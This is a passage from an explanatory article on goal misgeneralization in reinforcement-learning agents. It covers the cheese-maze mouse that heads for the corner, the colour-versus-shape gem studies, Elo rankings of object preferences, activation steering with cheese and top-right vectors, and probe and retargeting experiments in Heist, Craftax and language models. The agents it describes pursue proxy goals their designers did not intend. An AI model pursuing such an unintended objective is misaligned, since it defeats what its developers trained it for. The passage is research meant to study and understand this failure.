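- Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥, keeps a store of mazes where the mouse's estimated regret is high and trains on those.
- ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored mazes. In the main experiments these changes never moved the cheese into or out of the corner.

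With domain randomization, the mouse kept ignoring cheese away from the corner until α reached about 10%. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. Both regret-based methods produced mice that went to the cheese when α was 1%, and some versions worked at lower values. The best version, ACCEL given the exact highest reward available in each maze, succeeded at every α above zero. When α was zero, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

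The method depends on good estimates of regret. In the study's version of Keys and Chests, ACCEL had to estimate the best achievable reward from the agent's own past runs, and it did worse than domain randomization. An adversary that only looks for mazes with low reward does not work either. In the corner experiment, about 80% of the mazes it stored had unreachable cheese, so the mouse could learn little from them.

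The researchers also scored the mice on a proxy reward, never used in training, of 1 for first reaching the corner. This was to check that the low-scoring mice were pursuing the corner and had not just lost their skills. The mice that earned little true reward earned a lot of proxy reward, which confirms that they could still navigate. But the scores don't show that each mouse had a single fixed goal, because they are averages over 256 mazes. A mouse that went to the corner in most mazes and to the cheese in the rest could get the same averages as one that always ran to the corner and occasionally met the cheese on its way.

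Langosco's group drew the cheese position from a region near the corner in every training maze, so a larger region gave the network more variety in every batch. A further experiment also varied the size of the region, but used it only in the share of training mazes that distinguished the cheese from the corner. Domain randomization did badly at every region size, even when the cheese could be anywhere, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases. How often the cheese is away from the corner therefore matters, as well as how far away it is.

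How the maze is shown to the mouse also affects which goal it learns. In another of the study's games, the training mazes nearly always had the cheese on a dish, and the test mazes put the two in different places. The mouse's input was a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object was. With one grid for the cheese and one for the dish, even domain randomization produced mice that were fairly reliable at finding the cheese. With more grids repeating the dish's position, it was much more likely to produce mice that went for the dish. The extra grids didn't change the rewards or the information about where the cheese was, but they made the dish more prominent, which gave the network a slight bias towards it. Longer training corrected the problem when 1 training maze in 1,000 separated the two objects. When such mazes were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not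 match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

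## Whether agents rank objects the same way in every setting

In the mazes with cheese, the mouse chose between an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze where the agent chose between two objects. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. In testing, they replaced it with two new objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also at random spots. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The researchers summarised its behavioral objective as navigating to the yellow object.

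A more general version of that summary gives every object a fixed score, and the agent tends towards whichever object scores higher. A fixed objective is enough if the same scores predict the agent's choices in every maze. But if changing the background or the walls reverses how the agent ranks two objects, no fixed scores can predict its choices, and an observer needs a binding.

### What the agent could see

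Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the experiment and noticed that the objects often disappeared when the game shrank its image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

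This weakens the 89% figure. If the agent always took the gem in the half of the runs where the red line was invisible, it would need to take the gem in only 78% of the other runs to reach 89% overall. This rough correction ignores the invisible gems, but it suggests that a real preference remains. The shrinking also favoured colour over shape, because a visible object covered one to four pixels, enough to show a colour but hardly a shape.

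Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and redrawn objects that stayed visible. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. They tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes for each pair of objects. A competent agent accidentally steps on the object it doesn't prefer in about 20% of runs, so they treated reaching one object first in 80% of runs as a full preference.

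The researchers first trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original, but several had no preference. When they made the line green instead of red, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem. "Go to the yellow object" therefore describes only some of these agents, although all learned the same task.

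Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that agents differ in how they detect the yellow line. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids, so a network can learn to find the line in either. An agent that relies on the red grid will find a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green grid will find both. They think the agents that go to the green line rely on the green grid. But the gem and the green line are equally bright in that grid, so something else, probably shape, must make these agents choose the line.

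The researchers' own check only partly supports this explanation. If the choice of grid fully determined an agent's preferences, its preference between a green line and a red line should predict its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The researchers also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red grid contains the target, and expected the agents to agree with one another. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

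The background also affected agents' preferences. With the game's usual textures, their preference between the line and the gem depended considerably on whether the line was red or green, but on plain black this difference mostly disappeared. The researchers changed the background in training as well as in testing, so they were comparing different agents. The textures have uneven amounts of red, green and blue, which may affect the grid that an agent learns to use. The experiment does not show whether a trained agent would switch targets if only the texture behind the same maze changed. The best candidates for that test would be the agents with no overall preference, since an agent that went to the gem on some textures and to the line on others would look indifferent on average.

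Fixed scores also rule out circular preferences. If an agent with fixed scores prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one that preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. They attributed the circle to chance because all three preferences were close to even. But they tested each agent on only 11 pairs, which left few opportunities for a circle to appear.

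### One score per object

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young of the University of Cambridge, tests rankings much more stringently. Its mazes are 8-by-8 grids in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. Each square is 16 pixels wide in the image the agent receives, so shapes are visible but crude. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for every other step. An episode also ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the goal object.

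The goal objects come in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of each agent further, each with one of the eight red or black objects as a second goal. Blue would have added little, since red and blue each occupy one colour grid. This produced 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on reward, brought the total to 298.

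For testing, they added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran every agent for 100 episodes on each pair, or 27,600 episodes per agent, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. Training had never put two rewarded objects in the same maze, so it did not require an agent's choices to be consistent.

To check whether they were, the researchers gave each object a score V for each agent using the Elo system, which comes from chess ratings. The scores give the probability of choosing A over B as

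P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

How often the agent should choose one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. If B also scores 200 points more than C, then A is 400 points above C, and the agent should choose A over C about 91% of the time. The result for A and C can therefore be predicted from the other two comparisons. The researchers also gave "neither object" a score of zero, so a negative score means that the agent would more often reach nothing than reach that object.

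Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure averages over all the agents, including those trained with distractors, and excludes pairs where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 points on average. Some of that error is unavoidable, because over 100 episodes the measured rate for an agent with no preference will typically differ from 50% by about 4 points by chance.

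The result rules out one kind of context-dependence fairly well. If an object's appeal to the agent depended heavily on which other object was in the maze, scores from some pairs would predict other pairs badly. For most pairs, an object's score is much the same whichever object it is paired with.

### How training history sets the scores

Shape usually affected these agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of the original result with the gem. Brown and Young attribute this to the biases of the convolutional networks they used, which process images through small filters. The larger objects may also have made shape more influential. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. But whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained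 on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

An earlier goal also continued to affect what agents sought after training switched to a new one. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it developed less of a preference for the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross came to seek red more strongly but never sought crosses as much as an agent trained only on the red cross. In some of these cases, the agent's reward did not drop when the goal changed because it was already going to objects with the shared feature, so it had little to gain by learning anything else about the new goal.

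This makes the order of training matter when two goals share a feature. In those cases, crosses often had much less influence when they came second than when they came first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

They turned these observations into a model called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. The model keeps one weight for each of the ten colours and shapes, and does not run the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters. An object's value is the sum of its colour weight and its shape weight. The model predicts that the agent will choose an object with value v over "neither" with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

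The model then simulates training as an attempt to increase p, the probability of reaching the goal object. It maximises

p + τh(p),

where h(p) is largest at p = 1/2 and the number τ controls how strongly it holds p back from certainty. The maximum comes when the goal's value equals 1/τ. If u is the list of weights, and φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for every other, training to that point changes the weights to

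u + kMφ, with k = (1/τ − φ·u) / (φ·Mφ).

The numerator is how far the goal's value still has to rise. M is a table, fitted to the data, of how much training on one feature affects the weight on another. Its entry for the effect of cross on itself is 8.88, compared with 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamond, so cross gains weight fastest.

The fitted τ is 0.698, so training raises the goal's value to about 1.43. The results below come from applying the formula with the fitted table and initial weights of zero.

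| Training | Weight on red | Weight on cross | Weight on diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first two rows match the observation that one agent mostly sought crosses and the other mostly sought red. In the third row, red is already worth 0.80 when the second stage begins, so a red cross needs a smaller increase to reach 1.43, and the weight on cross ends up at 0.36 instead of 0.97. Psychologists know a similar effect in animals as blocking, and Brown and Young note the resemblance to a standard model of conditioning. Reversing the order, as in the last row, leaves cross with more than twice as much weight. (The full model starts slightly below zero and takes a limited number of small steps, so its figures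 differ a little.)

Brown and Young measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed probabilities match exactly. Guessing that all outcomes are equally likely gave an error of 0.368, and the model reduced this to 0.151. Fitting a separate score to every object for every agent would give 0.092, the lowest error that any account of this type can reach. The model closes almost four fifths of the gap between guessing and this minimum, using 57 fitted numbers instead of 7,152. It did nearly as well (0.153) on training histories not used in the fitting. When the researchers fitted it only to single-stage agents, its error on two-stage agents was 0.185, about half the error from guessing.

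A version that used only the last training stage did clearly worse, at 0.204. A version that used both stages but ignored their order reached 0.153 on the full data, only slightly worse than the complete model. Earlier training therefore matters a good deal, but the order of the stages explains little of the overall variation, although it has a clear effect for some pairs of goals.

This dependence on history does not count against the fixed-objective reading, which concerns what an agent pursues after training. Agents with different histories can have different objectives, and each can keep its own objective in every maze. The model provides a way to calculate R′ in advance, which the reading lacked in CoinRun and the cheese maze. It also shows that the last task an agent learned is a poor guide to its objective. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed even when only the random seed changed.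 Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so a ranking they report for a particular history might not hold in a second training run.

### What an average over mazes hides

The scores in Brown and Young's study summarise 100 episodes at a time. Suppose one agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring with 80% probability in any maze. A second agent always chooses the ring in the fifth of mazes that have a particular arrangement of walls, and always chooses the cross in the rest. Both agents reach the cross 80% of the time, so both get a score difference of about 241 points. The second agent has a binding that can't be detected from the scores. Even perfectly consistent scores across all 276 pairs would not rule one out.

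The mazes also made agents less likely to develop a binding from place to goal, because the goal was in a random square throughout training and no corner or wall could become a proxy for it. The cheese agent's training did offer such a proxy, and the cheese's distance from the corner best predicted the agent's choice. Evidence that agents rank visible objects consistently does not show that they would weigh an object against a place consistently.

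However, the choices of an agent with a fixed objective would also depend somewhat on layout, because path lengths vary. They could split 60 to 40 across mazes without any randomness, because the less valued object was sometimes much closer.

Because of the averaging, the 89.73% also cannot be compared with the 82.4% accuracy of the three-feature regression for the cheese maze. The regression predicted what the mouse did on a single run, while the Elo scores predict which object an agent reaches more often in 100 runs. If an agent reaches one object 60% of the time, scores that favour that object count as correct for the pair, even though they would be wrong about 40% of the individual runs.

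### Mixtures that nobody could explain

Dorn and colleagues tried to explain why agents choose the goals they do. They trained agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify only some of the possible goals. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the researchers often could not explain an agent's choice. They presented the work at the NeurIPS 2023 workshop *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which limited accepted papers to four pages, so it provides much less evidence than the 298 agents and 276 pairs.

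The two results can both be right. An agent may reach one object in 60% of mazes, as its scores predict, even if nobody can tell in advance which ones. So a mixture alone is not evidence for a binding. Agents with a composite objective also pursue several things, and an agent with two nearly equal scores will seem to have no clear preference.

But a mixture that stays unpredictable is hard to explain on either reading. A fixed objective should let us predict where the agent will go in a new maze. If we can predict only that it will go to A 60% of the time, the objective summarizes the agent's past choices without explaining them. The binding reading explains even less as long as nobody has identified the features that select the goal.

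Running the agent repeatedly in the same mazes would show whether the maze affects its choice. Suppose the agent runs 20 times in each of 200 mazes and goes to A in 60% of all runs. If the maze has no influence, the rates for individual mazes will cluster around 60%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points from chance alone. If the maze completely determines the choice, every rate will be 0% or 100%, and the standard deviation will be about 49 points. A result near 11 would mean no feature of the maze could improve on the scores, so there would be nothing for a binding to explain. A result well above 11 would mean the layout matters, and path length would be the first thing to check.

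## Whether the network holds a target that can be changed

The binding reading is most natural if a network first selects a target and then computes how to reach it. The direct test of this is retargeting, which means changing where an agent goes by editing its internal activations, without retraining it.

Mini and colleagues retargeted the n = 5 maze network, which was trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 block. So something inside the network steers the mouse and can be changed, but it is less clear whether that thing is a target.

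### Activations, channels and resampling

A network turns a picture into a move by passing it through layers of arithmetic. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture are called the layer's activations. They depend on the picture, unlike the weights, which stay the same once training ends.

Most layers of the maze network are convolutional. A small filter slides across the picture and produces one number for each position, and the resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. One channel might have high values where there are walls, and another where the mouse is. Because each filter covers only a small patch, a spot on the grid corresponds roughly to a spot in the maze.

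About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose high values moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the values are positive at the cheese and slightly negative almost everywhere else. When the researchers set the whole channel to zero, the mouse sought the cheese a little less and otherwise behaved as before.

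A channel can follow the cheese without having much influence on the mouse, so the team tested the eleven channels by resampling:

1. They ran the network on a second maze with different walls and recorded the eleven channels.
2. They ran it on the original maze, but replaced those channels with the recorded ones at the halfway point.
3. They let the remaining layers finish as usual and compared the mouse's move probabilities with the original ones.

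If the channels carry only the cheese's position, substituting a recording from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, even if the walls are very different. Substituting a recording from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

| What the team measured | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
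| How often the likeliest move at the decision square changed (eleven cheese channels, 200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
| Average change in move probabilities over all squares (eleven cheese channels, 30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| The same average for eleven other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

(For the last two rows, "elsewhere" means a maze drawn without regard to where its cheese was.)

The first row is the most informative because the cheese's position should matter most at the decision square. In most other squares, the mouse is in a corridor and would make the same move wherever the cheese was, so the averages are small. Even at the decision square, 60% of the most likely moves stayed the same with a false cheese position. Some of these mice were probably heading for the corner anyway, and in other mazes the false position may have been in the same direction as the real one.

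The 11% shows that the channels also carry something other than the cheese's position. In the second row too, changing only the rest of the maze had more effect through these channels than through random ones. The averages were weaker than the team expected, though they also suspected they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse.

### Steering the mouse with one number

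In the simplest edit, Mini and colleagues changed one activation out of 32,768. They set one spot in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked reliably when the spot was in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. They then took the shortest path from the start to that square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

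P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where pᵢ is the probability of making the i-th correct move and t is the number of moves. Taking the t-th root puts short and long paths on the same scale. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to a smaller value of +1.0.

These figures don't measure how often the mouse reaches its target. If every correct move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would have a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a mistake, or 2.6% at 0.695. It reaches its target more often than this because it can take a wrong step and still arrive. A member of the team guessed, without calculating, that editing about eleven activations would succeed about 50% of the time for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and 14% for targets in the bottom right.

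Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must also process the cheese's position outside the eleven channels. The edits raised the mouse's chance of reaching squares all over the maze, but the chance was lower for squares farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner.

After this treatment, the mouse usually still navigated competently, but to a place with no cheese. Mini and colleagues point out that if the network had used the cheese to work out where the top right was, conflicting information in the channels about the cheese's position could have badly damaged its ability to get through the maze. So information about where to go is at least partly separate from the skill of getting there, as the binding reading requires.

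### Two vectors with one-sided effects

The team's first successful edit was cruder and changed the whole layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times. The difference between the two sets of activations is what they call the cheese vector:

v = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese).

They then subtracted v from the activations at every step of the mouse's journey through that maze. At the starting square, this gives the activations for the maze without cheese, because A(with) − v = A(without). At other squares the activations are different, so the subtraction need not remove the effect of the cheese. Even so, across 100 mazes, subtracting v greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead of v made the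 mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent.

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, made a second vector, this one for the top-right corner. Peli had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when the maze had an open path to the extreme top-right square. Turner took a maze, opened such a path, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, including in some mazes where it had previously stopped at a dead end before reaching the corner. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

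Each vector works in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make it avoid the corner. Peli suggested that subtracting the cheese vector might remove the signal that there is cheese at a certain spot, whereas adding it would only repeat a signal the network already has.

Turner had no explanation for the top-right vector, but a similar one may work. The vector represents the difference that an open path to the extreme corner makes. In a maze without such a path, subtracting it may remove nothing, just as subtracting the cheese vector can't hide cheese in a maze that has none. If so, both vectors change what the network registers about the maze, not how much the mouse wants something.

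The way the vectors transfer between mazes supports the same conclusion. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, so the vector is tied to a place. When Turner took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it in a much larger one, the mouse went to the middle of the large maze. A stored position might explain this if the small maze's corner lay near the middle of the picture, but a general attraction to corners would not.

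Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco's group had trained. It worked on all those that detoured to reach cheese, though less cleanly on the n = 14 network. The n = 1 network ignores cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.

### A wish for cheese or a record of where it is

A reader commenting on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it could simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese would most obviously change the mouse's beliefs about the maze, and could leave its desires the same.

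One of the team's two replies was that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 steers the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel seems to start a slightly different computation that makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. If the channels only recorded the cheese's position, the network would not need several versions with different effects on behaviour.

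The team's other reply defined a cheese-seeking motivation as whatever part of the network's computation attracts the mouse to a place that changes with the cheese's position when cheese is present. On this definition, the record of the cheese's position is one component of the motivation, and changing it changes the motivation. They added that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that are not motivations, so it is unsurprising that a single part looks like mere bookkeeping.

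The second reply is reasonable as a definition, but it doesn't help to choose between the accounts of goal misgeneralization. In the earlier notation, the mouse pursues b(o(c)), where o(c) is the maze as the network represents it and b is the rule that picks a goal. An edit to o(c) and an edit to b can send the mouse to the same square. If "motivation" covers both, evidence that an edit changed the motivation doesn't show whether o(c) or b went wrong in the unedited mouse. The first reply is more useful because it makes an empirical claim that the channels feed different conditional computations. The evidence for this claim came mostly from watching the mouse, and the team said they did not yet understand how the later layers use any of these channels.

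The team's own results also partly support the reader. Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector from some mice and compared them with unedited mice in mazes without cheese. The behaviour was the same in two of the three mazes they illustrate but differed in the third, so they describe hiding the cheese as an important approximation to what the vector does but "not the whole story".

To the extent that the approximation holds, the experiment stops the network from registering the cheese. The mouse then heads for the top right, as the unedited mouse does when it misgeneralizes, so the natural failure could also come from not registering the cheese.

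### How far the network detects the cheese it ignores

In one simple version of recognition failure, the network never detects cheese in unfamiliar places. The eleven channels are evidence against this, since they follow the cheese around the maze. A stronger test is to plant false cheese by copying in activations from other mazes. When the team used mazes with cheese near the training region, the mouse went to the false position. When they used mazes with cheese in the bottom right, it usually went to the top right instead. The network therefore treated false cheese much as it treats real cheese.

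However, the copied activations came from the network's own processing, so a faint signal for distant cheese would have stayed faint after copying. The hand-made edits had the same strength wherever the researchers put them, and they too worked less well far from the path to the corner. Weak detection in the first half of the network can't explain that. But the later layers might fail to pick up a signal from an unusual place, and then the mouse would act as if the cheese were absent even though channel 55 showed it.

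A reader of the first write-up proposed finding where detection ends by subtracting the cheese vector at different layers. Subtracting it from the picture would erase the cheese. Subtracting it in later layers should have the same effect while the network is still decoding the picture, and stop working once the network has begun to plan its moves. The team had subtracted the vector at only one point, about halfway through the network.

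Another method is to train a probe, a small program that predicts a fact, such as the cheese's position, from a layer's activations. *High-level interpretability*, a research agenda from 2023, reports results from probes on maze networks from the same family. In the middle and later layers, the probes predicted the cheese's position more accurately from a network that seeks cheese than from one that goes to the top right or one with random weights. They predicted the position of a red gem, which the cheese-seeking network did not need, about as accurately from that network as from the random one.

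This suggests that networks keep the information they use and lose the rest. But a successful probe is only weak evidence that a network detects the cheese, because the probe beat its baseline even on the random network's convolutional layers. A random network scrambles the image but preserves some information about the cheese's position. The agenda also acknowledges that its methods cannot yet distinguish an agent's objective from other information it uses to choose actions. Probing the n = 5 network layer by layer, separately for mazes where it takes the cheese and mazes where it ignores it, would show whether information about the cheese fades in earlier layers when the network ignores it.

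### Channels that point the wrong way

The forum post that described direction channels examined the last convolutional layer, which is much closer to the mouse's choice of move. Its author made two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels whose activations changed. The activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 when the way was up and 1.9 when it was right. Channel 73 responded similarly to "right", and other channels to "left" and "down".

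The author then collected 25-by-25 mazes in which the mouse was at a decision square and channel 121 was high. When the cheese was in the training block, going up almost always led to it, and the mouse almost always went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually did not lead to the cheese.

The figures for channel 73 are clearer. When its activation was high and the cheese was in the training block, the mouse went right, toward the cheese, in 98% of mazes. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went right just as often, but that direction led to the cheese in only 33% of mazes and to the corner in the other 67%. In new mazes, the channel still predicted a move to the right but no longer reliably predicted a move toward the cheese.

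Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that the channel affects the mouse's behavior. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful, the mouse found the cheese 40% of the time without the edit and 52% of the time with it. The edit turned 157 failures into successes and 35 successes into failures.

Decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training block, and the comparison between the groups did not control for this difference. The direction signals are also spread over many channels, so no single channel determines the decision. Still, these results place the error before the last convolutional layer, because that layer already favours the wrong direction and the layers after it work as they did in training.

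About halfway through the network, eleven channels track where the cheese is. By the last convolutional layer, the network has a set of directions that may or may not lead there. If the most literal version of the binding reading is right, a stage in between should represent the chosen destination, which would be the cheese's square in some mazes and the corner in others. Nobody has found such a stage. The eleven channels don't qualify because they track the cheese, not the mouse's choice. The network might instead convert several attractions directly into tendencies to move up, down, left or right, without ever representing a destination.

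### An agent with four things to collect

The cheese maze has only one object, so a record of the target is hard to tell apart from a record of the object's position. Telling them apart is easier in a game with several objects. For a 2026 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, a student trained a smaller convolutional network on Heist, another Procgen game. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the matching locks and reach a gem.

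The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. To edit the network, the student added the same number to every activation in a layer. The agent went to the green key first in 94% of runs when 4.8 was added to one of the later convolutional layers, and to the red key first in 52% when 5.8 was subtracted. It could still navigate, but it more often collected nothing when the offset was large.

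A probe identified the current target object with 99.3% accuracy in a middle layer, but only at chance level in the last layer. Probe accuracy for the direction of the next move peaked later in the network, at 67.3%. This order matches the binding reading, in which the network first chooses an object and then works out a direction, and it is clearer evidence for that reading than anything in the cheese maze.

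The offset is harder to interpret. Some channels have strongly negative values in regions where the agent still has something to collect, and these values rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one episode, a channel's average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number at the start therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The agent may still be following the rule "collect the keys in order" but with a false record of how far it has got, which raises the belief-or-motivation problem again. This explanation doesn't account for why subtracting worked for the red key, since that should make the game look even earlier. The student could not explain it either.

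A more selective edit set the activations to zero over three arms of the cross. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained. These activations therefore mark places worth visiting, regardless of which object is there. Zero is within the activations' normal range, which makes this result more trustworthy than those from the offsets.

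The study covers only one game and one compact network, mostly at a single point in training, and the roles of individual channels drifted between saved versions. Another set of edits, which changed one spot in one channel, mostly needed values larger than 99.9% of those that occur naturally. Edits that extreme can redirect an agent through a mechanism the network doesn't ordinarily use.

### Agents that resist retargeting

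Researchers can't always find a target in an agent. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find one in a transformer of about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. Probes predicted the agent's likely goals well from its activations, but probes trained on the raw observations did just as well, so the accuracy showed only that the next goal was obvious from the situation. Using the probes to edit the activations did not redirect the agent.

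Copying weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transferred the 500 to 50,000 most relevant weights into the original. The original then did as well on the new task as the retrained copy. The researcher concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" tied to particular goals, and no general slot where any goal could be written.

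Results for language models are mixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers had a language model navigate a grid and replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with those from a run where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's chosen move did not change in any of 456 attempts. A larger model may store positions redundantly, as the cheese maze network does with the cheese's position, so editing one layer may leave enough copies intact to produce the same move.

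Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with a model that writes code. They found 122 attention heads (components that look up information from earlier in the text) whose output encodes the next subtask. Copying that output from a Python program into a C++ program made the model carry out the same subtask in C++ up to 96% of the time. In an attention head, one set of numbers determines what it looks for and another determines what it finds, and the researchers can replace either set separately. This is close to the distinction between wish and belief that is missing for channel 55. But the prompt specified the model's subtasks, so the experiment doesn't show how a network that has to infer its own target picks the wrong one.

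### What a successful edit proves

The maze mouse can be retargeted, so its network can't be a memorised sequence of moves and its only objective can't be to reach the corner. In either case, a false cheese position would have no effect. But an agent with one fixed objective can also be retargeted. If its objective is to get the cheese and researchers change the cheese's position in its internal record, it will go to the new position for the same reason it went to the old one.

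The composite objective also predicts when retargeting should fail. In the earlier example, the mouse fetches cheese that is at most four steps farther from the decision square than the corner is. Suppose the corner is 10 steps away and the real cheese 20, so the mouse goes to the corner. Writing in a false cheese position 12 steps away would redirect it, but one 18 steps away would not. The mouse's weights on cheese and corner would be the same throughout. Mini and colleagues found that retargeting got harder as the target's distance from the path to the corner increased. For a false cheese position, that distance equals the distance from the decision square.

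Evidence for the binding reading would have to come from an edit that changes which goal the mouse pursues without changing the recorded position of either. The top-right vector is the nearest candidate. Mini and colleagues suspect that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner and that adding the vector raises it. But even an adjustable priority could be a constant weight in an unedited mouse. Testing this requires measuring how strongly the vector is present at the decision squares of ordinary mazes. If the priority is a fixed weight, the vector's strength should be about the same in all of them. If it instead rises when the cheese is far from the corner, and predicts the mouse's choice after controlling for both path lengths, then the maze is affecting which goal the mouse pursues.

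## Tasks in which the right target changes

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the designers wanted the agent to pursue the same object in every level. In other tasks the right target depends on circumstances, so even a perfect agent has to infer it from what it observes. The binding reading should fit these tasks best. The richest example is the sphere agent that followed an anti-expert, and simpler ones involve shields, trees and keys.

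### Following a partner that is always wrong

The scoring rules in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* explain why a wrong partner lowers the agent's score so much. The agent earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters, whichever it is, and 1 point for each later sphere that continues the rewarded order. If it enters a wrong sphere, it loses 1 point and starts again as if that sphere were its first. Going round the order backwards earns as much as going forwards, so an agent that guesses an order for n spheres is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1 in 3 for four spheres and 1 in 12 for five.

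Suppose the rewarded order is A, B, C, D, E, but the partner visits the spheres in the order A, C, E, B, D. Every sphere after the first is wrong, so an agent that follows this partner into ten spheres scores 1 − 9 = −8, while one that follows an expert into ten spheres scores 10.

*Goal Misgeneralization* tested the trained agent with an expert, a randomly acting partner and an anti-expert, using 100 random seeds for each. The worlds were 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres, and the partner never left. According to the notes on the *Goal Misgeneralization* videos, the agent did about as well as the expert when paired with one. It followed the anti-expert just as closely and got a large negative score, whereas acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

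The agent receives its past rewards as an input, and it could have used them to work out the rewarded order as well as to notice that something was wrong. In the example, the penalty for going from A to C means that A and C are not neighbours in that order. The next two penalties, for going from C to E and from E to B, rule out those pairs as well. The neighbours of C must then be B and D, and the neighbours of E must be A and D, so the only possible order is A, B, C, D, E (in either direction). An agent that kept track of the penalties could stop following its partner after the third one and score 1 − 3 + 6 = 4 over the same ten spheres.

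### Why training did not teach it to use the penalties

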